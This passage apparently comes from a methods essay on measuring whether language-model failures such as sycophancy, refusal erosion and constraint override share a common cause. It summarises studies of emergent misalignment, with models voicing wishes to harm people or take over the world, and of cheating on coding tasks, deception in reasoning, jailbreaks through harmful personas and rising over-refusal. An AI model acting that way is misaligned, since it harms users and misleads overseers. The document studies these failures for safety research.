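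A shifted intercept can even create a factor. Suppose the same program also scores an instruction never to discuss a certain subject, and the phrase again adds 12 points to the scores of B's models. Suppose also that the two behaviours are unrelated within each family, that each score has a standard deviation of 10 points within each family, and that half the models come from each family. The family averages then lie 6 points either side of the overall average on both scores. This raises each variance from 100 to 136 and the covariance from 0 to 36. The pooled correlation is therefore 36/136, or 0.26, even though the correlation within each family is zero.

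The most direct check is to have people grade some replies from each family, then compare how often the program mistakes a failure for a refusal. If the error rates differ between families, the tester should fix the scoring before the factor analysis.

### Why the standard test is out of reach

The usual test of invariance is a multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. The analyst fits the factor model in every group, first with separate loadings and intercepts, then with loadings held equal across groups, then with intercepts held equal too. If a restriction makes the fit much worse, that level of invariance does not hold.

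This check requires far more models per family than developers release. With four indicators, each family has 12 quantities to estimate: four loadings, four intercepts and four remainder variances. A family of four models supplies only 16 scores, and the standard method can't run unless a family has more models than indicators. Twelve indicators would require at least 13 models per family, and many more for a useful answer. Even a simple comparison of averages is imprecise with so few models. If scores within a family have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of four models has a standard error of about 7 points, so the 12-point bonus in the example could be due to chance.

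Running each model hundreds of times produces plenty of data but doesn't solve the problem. The factor analysis then describes how one model's answers vary from run to run, which may not resemble how models differ from each other. One of the open questions in AI measurement that Sühr and colleagues list is whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population.

### What a tester can do instead

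One substitute is to refit the factor model with each family left out in turn. If the loadings change a lot, the result depends on the family left out. A small change is weaker evidence, because a family with two models out of 24 has little influence on the loadings even if the test works quite differently for it.

If two groups are large enough for separate factor analyses, a tester can compare their loadings with Tucker's congruence coefficient, φ (phi):

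φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

Here a and b are an indicator's loadings in the two groups, and Σ sums over the indicators. A value of 1 means the loadings have the same pattern, and researchers conventionally treat 0.95 or more as equivalence.

That convention is far too generous for a general factor. If the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one group and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the other, the best indicator in one group is the worst in the other, yet φ is 1.64 / 1.74, or 0.94. If the second group's loadings were in random order, φ would average 0.97. Congruence also ignores intercepts and the overall size of the loadings, so φ is 1 even when every loading in one group is half the matching loading in the other. An observed φ should therefore be compared with the values that shuffled loadings produce.

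Tests of single items look for bias in more detail. Psychologists call such bias differential item functioning. For one item, such as the request for a forged landlord's reference, a tester can fit

log-odds of holding firm = a + b × (score on the other items) + c × (family)

where "family" is 1 for the family under test and 0 for the rest. If c is clearly above zero, the family does better on this item than its other results predict. Adding a product of the score and the family tests whether the item also separates models less sharply in that family, which would be a difference in loading. Repeated runs make each model's result more precise, but they don't add models, so the analysis has to treat them as repeated measurements.

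Uneven training is a likely source of item bias. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law can raise a model's total score without making it more capable in general. Similarly, models that a developer has trained on requests for forged references might do well on that item and no better on the rest.

Item tests can miss a bias that affects every item equally. In the stock phrase example, every refusal item raises family B's score by the same amount, so the other items predict the inflated score and c stays near zero. To detect this, the tester needs a few items that they have good reason to think are unbiased, such as ones graded by people.

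### Developers' behavioural signatures

Some evidence suggests that models from different developers differ consistently across many behaviours. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on 18 dimensions, including several kinds of sycophancy, overconfidence and false balance. Each item was a short passage with blanks. One blank measured the dimension, with five options scored from 1 to 5, and the others were decoys.

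Fourteen dimensions had a scale with one end defined as a failing. The five developers with complete data ranked in a fairly consistent order across these dimensions, with a Kendall's W of 0.527, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Anthropic had the best average rank (1.64) and Meta the worst (4.50). Some agreement was inevitable because five of the 14 dimensions are kinds of sycophancy and two are versions of false balance. But W is still about 0.46 when calculated from the published ranks without the sycophancy dimensions and one version of false balance.

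A general factor would produce this pattern, but so would a habit in how a family's models choose among five options. Bosnjakovic found no consistent order on three dimensions without a right answer, such as optimism about the future with AI. This doesn't count against a general answering habit, because with only three dimensions even a W of 0.53 would not have been statistically significant.

The averages also hide large differences between models from the same developer. Meta's low position depends partly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On false balance, Llama 3.3 70B did better than all three Anthropic models, and leaving out the 8B model moves Meta from fifth place to third. Differences within developers were about as large as differences between them, so a model's family is a poor substitute for its own score.

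### Architecture, reasoning and generation

A test could work differently depending on a model's developer, its architecture, its generation, or whether it was trained to reason at length before answering. These groupings overlap, so a tester should check each one separately and, where possible, compare models from the same developer.

Dense models use their whole network for every token, while mixture-of-experts models use only part of it. Hybrids combine the usual transformer design with another way of processing sequences. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* found no reliable link between architecture and models' self-reports. But only six of its models were mixtures of experts, and only two were hybrids, fewer than the three it required for a group. It also compared average scores, and equal averages don't show that the loadings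 or intercepts match.

Reasoning is easier to study because many models can run with more or less of it. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had six models fill in workplace questionnaires while playing Lithuanian employees, with reasoning set to minimal and then to high. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had scores that changed clearly more between the two settings than between repeated runs. Adding or subtracting a constant can't remove an effect that varies this much between models. Reasoning can matter much more in a test of behaviour, as it did for Hermes-4 70B in Camassa and Shiller's study. Testing the same models in both settings lets a tester compare the loadings without confusing the effect of reasoning with that of the developer, provided the analysis accounts for each model appearing twice.

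Scores may also not be comparable across model generations. Bosnjakovic reports that newer models from four developers were less sycophantic than their predecessors. The newer models may really be steadier, or their training may have included material resembling published sycophancy tests, which would raise their intercepts on those tests alone. New, unpublished items would help distinguish these explanations. If the newer models lose most of their advantage on the new items, the older items are no longer comparable across generations.

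### A questionnaire written for language models

The same 25-model study shows why it helps to leave out one developer at a time. Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, wrote 240 statements about how an assistant behaves, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Models from 17 developers rated how well each statement described them, giving each rating 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras kept 100 of the statements, which formed five factors.

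| Factor | High scorers describe themselves as | Correlation with human ratings of behaviour | Lowest congruence after removing a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adaptable and engaged | 0.18 | 0.893 (Google) |
| Deference | Staying in scope and withholding judgement | −0.10 | 0.955 (Mistral) |
| Guardedness | Cautious, refusing ambiguous requests | −0.14 | 0.806 (Anthropic) |
| Boldness | Original and opinionated | 0.10 | 0.839 (Google) |
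| Verbosity | Adding disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.611 (OpenAI) |

Most of the structure stayed the same. In 13 of the 17 refits, every factor had a congruence of at least 0.90 with the original, and in all 17, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed on the same factor. High values are expected, though, because each refit shares at least 21 models with the full sample, and Contreras rotated each solution to match the original as closely as possible.

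The exception is verbosity, which fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. One of them, GPT-5.4 Nano, rated itself 3.72 standard deviations below average on verbosity. It accounts for about 58% of the variance in the published verbosity scores, so the factor may depend more on this one model than on anything OpenAI's models share. Leaving out individual models as well as whole developers would settle this.

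Deference and guardedness are the factors closest to sycophancy and refusal. They are almost uncorrelated in the factor analysis (0.09), but the models' average scores on the two sets of statements correlate at −0.64. Averages can pick up weak loadings on other factors, which may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's three models, which described themselves as unusually deferential and unguarded, also make the negative correlation considerably stronger. Without them, it is about −0.45 in the published scores. All 25 models rejected the deferential statements, with averages between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5, so they had little room to differ on that factor.

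The study can't show whether one general factor would have been enough. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, and Contreras chose five factors after comparing solutions with five to nine. The five-factor solution also fitted poorly by the usual standard, with a CFI of 0.646.

A more basic limitation is that the questionnaire barely predicts behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests, and 151 people rated 300 of them on the same five qualities. Across models, self-descriptions correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the weak correlation, because those ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by AI judges. On guardedness, which people rated most reliably, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while people placed it almost two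 standard deviations above average.

Verbosity was the partial exception, at 0.40, but its confidence interval includes zero. Self-described verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. Even scores from the questionnaire's two formats, direct statements and multiple-choice scenarios on the same subjects, were nearly uncorrelated (−0.07).

The human ratings also give a different result for deference and guardedness. In the published scores, the two correlate at about −0.22 across models, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.57 to 0.19. It is therefore still unclear whether these tendencies are unrelated or opposed in actual behaviour, and a stable factor in self-descriptions can't show which.

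### When self-descriptions do match behaviour

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger links between models' answers and their behaviour under some conditions. The researchers gave 11 models four behavioural tasks, including one in which others pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. Before each task, the model answered questions about its intentions and attitudes regarding that specific behaviour. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, then correlated answers with behaviour across about 54 runs of each model.

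| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The link for sycophancy disappeared when the questionnaire was not in the conversation. The models' self-descriptions stayed fairly consistent between the two conditions (0.59), but their sycophantic behaviour did not (−0.02). The earlier answers seem to have influenced what the models did next, so the 0.47 is mostly an effect of the questionnaire. The result for honesty is better evidence of a link that doesn't depend on priming.

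These results don't contradict the 0.09 in the 25-model study. Kocielnik and colleagues measured whether a model's behaviour changes along with its self-description when its settings change. Contreras measured whether models that describe themselves as more guarded also behave more guardedly than other models, which is the evidence needed to compare models. Answers to specific questions also correlated with behaviour much more strongly than answers to broad ones. Even in the same conversation, scores on the Big five, the standard set of human personality traits, correlated with behaviour at no more than 0.07 on the sycophancy, honesty and risk tasks.

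The differences between models suggest that invariance may not hold. In the same conversation, the average correlation between self-description and behaviour was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If self-description were an indicator of behaviour, its loading would change sign between two models from one developer.

### Human questionnaires in language models

Questionnaires written for people have done even worse. In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people, and to each of three GPT models about 400 times. They would have preferred a multi-group test of invariance, but that requires the expected structure to fit in each group first. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions every time, which ruled out factor analysis of its answers. For the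 main questionnaire, the confirmatory model produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 and no solution for GPT-4. An exploratory analysis then found a factor made up almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, a sign that the models were responding more to the wording than the content.

A researcher who checked only the correlations between traits might have missed this failure and concluded that the questionnaire worked. In people, honesty and humility correlated negatively with four dark traits, such as sadistic cruelty, as theory predicts. GPT-4's scores also showed negative correlations, of about −0.23, although its answers had no sensible factor structure.

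*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) studied differences between models, which is closer to what a test of instability needs. It gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Comparisons of models before and after instruction training suggested that the training shifted answers towards socially desirable traits.

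A response habit could produce that kind of merging. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, so their average scores on regular and reversed statements correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. Language models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.81. In a test of yielding, valid corrections serve as the reversed statements, which is another reason to include them.

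Congruence coefficients can also hide a poor match. In the full audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 37 models answered workplace questionnaires as 100 real Lithuanian employees, using a prompt that gave each employee's age, job and other details. The researchers compared the factor structure of each model's answers with that of the employees' own answers. To estimate how much congruence would arise by chance, they shuffled the item labels on the model's loadings 500 times and recalculated congruence each time.

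| Questionnaire | Mean congruence | Mean after shuffling | Models clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.828 | 0.365 | 30 of 37 |
| Work engagement | 0.859 | 0.764 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.802 | 0.708 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16 of 37 |

Work performance provides much stronger evidence of a match than work engagement, although engagement has the highest congruence. On work performance, all 30 models with a valid factor solution had congruence above chance, and the other seven had no valid solution. On engagement, ten models were within the range of chance, including one with a congruence of 0.856.

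The models' answers also distinguished less clearly between subscales than people's answers did. On average, 67% of subscale pairs were too closely related to count as distinct, compared with 33% in the human data. The models were playing assigned people, so this result describes simulated respondents rather than the models' own tendencies. Still, AI raters in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* similarly seemed to blur the facets of sycophancy.

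### Whether strict invariance asks too much

Some researchers think full invariance is an unreasonable requirement. The argument comes from cross-cultural studies, where few questionnaires meet that requirement. Didenko and colleagues report that Welzel, Funder, Gardiner and others argue it is too restrictive for useful comparisons, while Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Sühr and colleagues insist on invariance for claims about a trait, but accept that a benchmark can rank models usefully without measuring a trait.

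Didenko and colleagues use a looser standard, that models should keep roughly the same rank order when the test conditions change. They gave 20 models 224 scenarios about cultural values, each with two defensible options. Scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' rank order agreed well above chance across topics, roles, languages and temperatures.

Stable ranks are useful evidence, but they don't rule out a bias that affects a family in the same way in every condition. Family B's stock phrase would raise its score by the same amount on every topic, so its rank would be wrong even though it was stable. The cultural values test may have a bias of this kind. The option that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify its position. The order never changed in the main study, so a model that favoured second options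 would have an advantage in every condition. A pilot found no substantial effect of order, but its records leave out the number of scenarios, the models tested and the size of any effect.

A workable compromise is to work out how large a bias would change the conclusion. If, judging by people's grades, the scoring program favours family B by at most 5 points, a 20-point lead over family A is probably real, but a 4-point lead could be due to the bias. For a factor analysis, the tester can subtract a range of plausible biases from B's scores and refit the model each time. If one factor fits best whether the assumed bias is 0 or 12 points, that conclusion depends little on exact invariance. If the factor disappears at 6 points, the tester needs better scoring before claiming that the behaviours share a factor.

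## Testing whether the behaviours move together inside one model

A factor that passes these checks only describes how models differ from one another. It doesn't show that anything inside a model produces all four behaviours, or that training a model out of one would reduce the other three. To find out, a tester has to change one behaviour in a model and check whether the other three change too.

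### Why a factor between models may not hold within one

Molenaar argued in 2004, and again in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (2015), that a factor analysis of the differences between people need not resemble a factor analysis of one person's changes over time, even if both use the same tests. For normally distributed scores, the two are sure to agree only if each person's scores behave the same way throughout, with no trends or cycles, and everyone follows the same model, with the same number of factors and the same loadings. A process that meets both conditions is called ergodic.

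Language models probably fail both. In Kruthof's experiments, adherence to the brief trended downward until the second turn and then levelled off. Kocielnik and colleagues found that self-description and behaviour correlated positively in one Claude model and negatively in another, so models don't all follow the same pattern.

*Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) gives an example of a relationship within one person that is reversed across people. When people have to type faster, they make more errors, but fast typists usually make fewer errors than slow ones because skill makes them both quick and accurate.

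The same could happen with language models. Suppose a tester runs three models under three system prompts, which are standing instructions from the company that deploys the model. The first prompt says to agree with customers but enforce the rules, the second is neutral, and the third says to correct customers but be flexible about the rules. Each cell shows the sycophancy rate, then the refusal erosion rate.

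| | Agree, enforce rules | Neutral | Correct, bend rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 10%, 30% |
| Model B | 50%, 30% | 40%, 40% | 30%, 50% |
| Model C | 70%, 50% | 60%, 60% | 50%, 70% |

The two behaviours have a correlation of 1 across models under any one prompt, but −1 across prompts within any one model. Pooling all nine cells gives 0.60, which describes neither pattern. A developer who knew only the correlation across models might expect the third prompt to reduce both failures, but in every model it reduces sycophancy and increases refusal erosion.

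Comparisons between models can still be useful. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that much of the evidence that smoking causes cancer came from comparing different people. A factor found across models is likewise a reason to look for a shared cause, and it rules out some explanations.

### What an intervention can show

Testers have an advantage over psychologists here, because they can copy a language model exactly. They can train one copy, leave the other alone, and attribute any reliable difference to the training.

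Such an experiment could separate two explanations that predict the same correlations across models. If the scores correlate only because some developers work harder than others on every behaviour, training a copy against sycophancy alone would leave the other three behaviours unchanged. If the behaviours share a cause and the training changes it, all four should improve.

The one-factor model also predicts how much each score should change, provided the loadings describe changes within a model as well as differences between models. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, training that lowers the factor by half a standard deviation should lower the four scores by 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations. Very different proportions would suggest that the training had changed more than one thing.

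If the change doesn't spread to other behaviours, that is weaker evidence, because the training may have changed only what is specific to sycophancy and left the shared cause intact. For the same reason, Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't rule out a common factor by steering praise and agreement separately.

No published experiment has trained a model against one of the four behaviours and then measured all four. The existing interventions are still informative, but a broad improvement is evidence about instability only if the tests measured yielding. A model that refuses more often could score higher on many safety tests at once, and training that rewards several good habits could improve several behaviours even if they have no shared cause.

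### Rewarding good behaviour in health conversations

OpenAI's researchers found that training on one subject can improve behaviour in many others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they compared two models trained identically for 95% of the compute. For the other 5%, one model was trained on ordinary data and the other was rewarded for beneficial behaviour in health conversations. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its scores rose by a mean of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Fourteen of the gains and one of the two declines were statistically significant.

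The paper discusses four of these evaluations individually. The largest gain was in not cheating on impossible coding tasks, where the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400. There were smaller gains on questions about alignment and on avoiding deception in the model's reasoning. The change on the fourth evaluation, which covers general misalignment, was not significant. None of the four evaluations measures whether a model gives up a position under pressure.

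A second model, trained on conversations from twelve domains, came closer. Its training rewarded 15 traits, including handling conflict without giving in and pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules. These two resemble resistance to sycophancy and to constraint override, but neither was among the seven traits the researchers tested directly.

They did test whether this model resisted harmful instructions. They began health and mental health conversations with a prompt telling the model to play either a careless or a careful medical adviser. The table shows the average alignment scores.

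| Prompt | Ordinary training | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Careless adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Careful adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The careless prompt lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.251 but the trained model's by only 0.119. The careful prompt helped both about equally, so the trained model wasn't just ignoring instructions. But the prompt came before the model had taken any position, so the result shows that the trained model resists bad instructions, not that it resists pressure to change its position.

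More frequent refusals explain some of the improvement. On the alignment evaluations, the model trained on twelve domains refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model. Among cases that neither model refused, the twelve-domain model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. But seven of those evaluations test traits that its training rewarded. On the other 13, the average gain from the published figures is 0.061, and the difference is close to zero for scheming and for deception in the model's reasoning. The researchers report no such check for the health-only model, but its gain on the coding tasks probably doesn't come from refusals, since the twelve-domain model refused those tasks less often than the ordinary model.

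A bigger difficulty is that the health training covered one subject but several behaviours, since good conduct in a health conversation can include accuracy, caution and admitting uncertainty. If a model learns honesty from medical questions and is then more honest about code, one behaviour has spread to a new subject, which is different from one behaviour changing another. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that the evaluations may share features with the trained traits, and see this as part of their hypothesis that alignment has only a few dimensions. Testing that hypothesis would require training one narrow behaviour, such as by rewarding a model only for keeping correct answers when a user objects.

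### Emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour can spread in a similar way. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, describe how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further) on computer code with security flaws. Some of the model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared in about 20% of answers to eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but in only 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

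OpenAI's researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a model to give bad medical advice. Its scores fell by 0.35 on a health test and by 0.46 on general alignment questions.

One explanation is that the narrow training brings out a character the model had already learned to imitate. In an OpenAI paper, Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal directions that correspond to toxic characters, and steering a model along them increased misaligned behaviour on a wide range of tasks. Showing that instability has a common cause would require this kind of evidence, in which changing one direction changes many behaviours.

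But a malicious character is not necessarily an unstable one. A model with a domineering character might refuse less often and also argue more with a user who corrects it. Emergent misalignment therefore makes a shared cause of instability more plausible but doesn't show that one exists.

It is also less common than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and separately on secure code to subtract the effect of fine-tuning itself. Each model completed 240 sentences on subjects such as power, deception and violence, and an AI judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly worse after insecure code in both training runs. Three more models were significantly worse in one run.

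Counting significant results probably makes the effect look rarer than it is. In the first run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's decline of 1.34 points was not significant, although Qwen3-235B's smaller decline of 1.02 points was. Models that started out better aligned also deteriorated more, so some of the others may have had little room to get worse.

DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before any measurable misalignment appeared, so learning the narrow task didn't require broad misalignment. The result of an experiment on instability could also depend on when training stops. A short run might reduce only sycophancy, while a longer one might change the other behaviours too.

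Schreiber and Goldstein's test doesn't measure instability. They designed the sentences not to invite harmful answers, in order to exclude sycophancy and willingness to comply with harmful requests. Refusals are unlikely to matter either, because the model is completing neutral sentences. The result is an average over eight categories, so it doesn't show that all of them changed together.

### Limiting drift along one internal direction

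Another way to look for a common cause is to change a model's activations without retraining it. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in those activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Researchers can use them to monitor, strengthen or weaken a trait. But finding a separate vector for each trait doesn't show whether the traits have anything in common.

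In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for something more general by having three open models play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They averaged each model's activations for each character. The first principal component of these averages separated characters that resemble a helpful assistant from those that don't. The researchers then defined an "assistant axis" as the model's average activation when behaving normally minus its average across the characters.

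Since a first component proves little by itself, Lu and colleagues tested what happened when they limited movement along the axis, in two of the models. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, h as the model's activations and τ (tau) as a threshold, the rule is

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The product h·v measures how far the activations point towards the assistant end. If the product is 3 and the threshold is 5, the rule adds 2v to the activations, which raises the product to 5. If the product is above 5, the rule changes nothing. Lu and colleagues applied this rule at 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

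The models also received jailbreaks that told them to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without the limit, they produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time in the three models. The limit reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

Refusals don't seem to explain much of this. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant end, refusals rose only slightly, and most replies redirected the user to something harmless. A test with harmless requests that look harmful would settle this, but none of the four capability tests includes such requests.

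The jailbreaks don't test refusal erosion, because the model hadn't refused first. The evidence on sycophancy comes from individual conversations. In one, Qwen told a user who believed he was awakening the model that he was "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When Lu and colleagues replayed his messages with the limit in place, the model's replies were more measured. So one intervention reduced harmful compliance in a large test and sycophancy in a few examples. These reductions may still not reflect a single cause, because a direction averaged over hundreds of characters could combine several traits.

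The study also gives reason to doubt that long conversations gradually make a model less stable. Models moved away from the assistant end of the axis during emotional or philosophical conversations, but hardly at all during coding. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. If the failures work in the same way, a tester comparing short and long conversations should end both with the same message.

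### Whether other failures follow sycophancy

If sycophancy shares a cause with other failures, training a model to be more sycophantic might increase those failures too. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, fine-tuned several models on sycophantic answers and then tested them for untruthfulness, deception, misaligned opinions and compliance with harmful requests. Each rose by less than 5 percentage points. This is evidence against a very broad common cause, but the harmful requests came without pressure from a user, so the models could still have become more likely to give in when someone insists.

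Other training moves two failures in opposite directions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that favour the answers a model gives most consistently. These methods reliably reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. The paper suggests that they reinforce sycophancy because it is a consistent habit, and filter out reward hacking because it varies more. A single cause that made both failures better or worse together would not produce this result.

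In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) asked whether existing safety scores predict how a model changes under later training. They trained 11 small models in three settings: therapy, everyday advice and political questions. In each setting, half the simulated users rewarded the model for telling them what they wanted to hear. The researchers measured exploitation as how much more harmfully a model treated these users than the rest.

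The table shows how earlier test scores correlated with that gap. A negative correlation means that models with higher scores exploited users less.

| Score before training | Therapy | Advice | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy | 0.31 | −0.87 | −0.57 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| General capability | −0.63 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Resistance to jailbreaks and most of the other safety benchmarks predicted almost nothing. Resistance to sycophancy was a strong predictor only in the advice setting, where capability predicted exploitation slightly better. More capable models in this collection also tended to be more sycophantic, as Ren and colleagues had found, so some of the −0.87 may reflect capability.

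If a general weakness made models easy to corrupt, resistance to jailbreaks should have predicted exploitation too. The study is too small to rule out such a weakness, because with 11 models the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.07 runs from about −0.55 to 0.64. The study also compares models with each other and measures only the behaviour that the training rewarded, so it can't show whether learning to please users changes anything else inside a model.

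The effect of the setting is better supported. Larger models exploited users less than smaller models did in therapy, but more in the other two settings. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the models in the advice setting that they were therapists, the larger models no longer exploited users more. A tester who trains against sycophancy in one setting could therefore get a different result in another.

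### Changing sycophancy and measuring refusals

In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) come closest to the missing experiment. They changed sycophancy in three Qwen3.5 models and measured refusals with and without user pressure.

Their method reduces sycophancy by adding it during training. They found the internal feature that differed most between sycophantic and independent answers to the same request, then fine-tuned each model on sycophantic answers while artificially switching that feature on. Because the feature already produced some of the sycophancy, the model had less to learn. When they stopped activating the feature after training, the model was less sycophantic than one fine-tuned on the same answers in the ordinary way.

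The refusal tests used 296 harmful requests. In the pressure version, each request ended with a short appeal to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment. The first two columns show how the special training changed sycophancy and refusals of the plain requests, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The third shows how much ordinary fine-tuning reduced refusals under pressure, and the fourth shows how much the special training recovered. All numbers are in percentage points.

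| Model | Sycophancy | Plain refusals | Refusals under pressure: lost | Refusals under pressure: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | −43.0 | −7.1 | 7.8 | 17.6 |
| 9B | Large fall | Slight fall | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| 35B | −53.5 | +1.7 | 27.7 | 26.4 |

Reducing sycophancy didn't reliably change how often the model refused without pressure, but it came with many more refusals under pressure. We would expect this if sycophancy and refusal erosion both came from susceptibility to social pressure, while the initial decision to refuse depended on something else. The result fits a social pressure factor better than a general safety factor.

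A general increase in refusals is unlikely to explain the result for the 35B model. In the version that recovered 26.4 points under pressure, plain refusals rose by only about 5 points from roughly 80%, though they had room to rise further. Testing the same appeals on harmless requests would check this more directly.

Other features of the design make the link less certain:

- Harmful requests were one of seven kinds of example that the researchers used to find the sycophancy feature, so the feature may partly represent compliance itself.
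- Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless, so sycophancy may not account for all of the initial loss.
- Random features sometimes increased plain refusals as much as the sycophancy feature did. The comparison under pressure covers only the sycophancy feature, so a random one might have done as well there too.
- The results under pressure come from selected versions of each model, some of which used revised training settings that the researchers call exploratory. The plain and pressured results in the table therefore don't always describe the same version.

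The study also put the pressure in the same message as the request, so the model had no earlier refusal to abandon. It didn't measure constraint override or reasoning drift.

### The missing experiment

The full experiment would train a separate copy of one model against each of the four behaviours, then measure all four in every copy. Training only against sycophancy could show that this also reduces refusal erosion, but not whether training against refusal erosion would reduce sycophancy.

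The training has to target only one behaviour. For sycophancy, it could reward the model for keeping a correct answer when a user objects and for changing a wrong answer when a user gives a good reason. The conversations should contain no harmful requests, standing instructions or long chains of reasoning. Otherwise the training might improve several behaviours directly, and the tester couldn't tell whether improving one had improved the others.

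The training also has to reduce sycophancy enough to produce a detectable change in other behaviours. *BrokenMath* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-4B not to go along with false mathematical claims lowered its sycophancy rate only from 55.5% to 50.9%. If reasoning drift followed in proportion to the loadings (0.5 for drift and 0.8 for sycophancy), and both rates varied equally across models, it would fall by about 2.9 points. An 80% chance of detecting such a small change in a rate near 50% would require about 4,700 conversations with each version of the model. If sycophancy fell by 40 points, the expected fall in drift would be 25 points, and about 63 conversations with each version would be enough.

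Each trained copy needs a control copy that sees the same conversations with a different reward. OpenAI's researchers made such a control for the beneficial-trait conversations by rewarding general helpfulness instead. The control showed no significant gains on ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. Training another copy to be more sycophantic would show whether the other behaviours also get worse.

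Every copy should also be tested on harmless requests, valid corrections and general capability, because training against one failure can make the model worse in other ways. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), one form of training cut the success rate of harmful requests to Gemma 3 4B from 88.8% to 3.9% on one test, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered on another test fell from 98.1% to 81.9%.

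Each condition needs more than one training run, because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models changed significantly in one run but not in the other. Three runs of each of the four kinds of training, plus three runs of a shared control, would make 15 copies of each model. Six models from different developers would require 90 copies. This is practical for small open models, but emergent misalignment was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, so a null result in small models might not apply to large ones.

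The tester can then apply a version of the product rule to the results. If one cause links the behaviours, any training should change the behaviours it didn't target in proportion to their loadings. Suppose training against sycophancy lowers constraint override by 12 points and reasoning drift by 10. If training against refusal erosion shifts the shared cause half as far, it should lower them by 6 and 5, and the cross-products would be equal (12 × 5 = 10 × 6). If it lowered them by 1 and 9 instead, the cross-products would be 12 × 9 = 108 and 10 × 1 = 10, and a single cause would not be enough to explain the results. With real results, the tester would have to allow for noise and for rates already near 0% or 100%.

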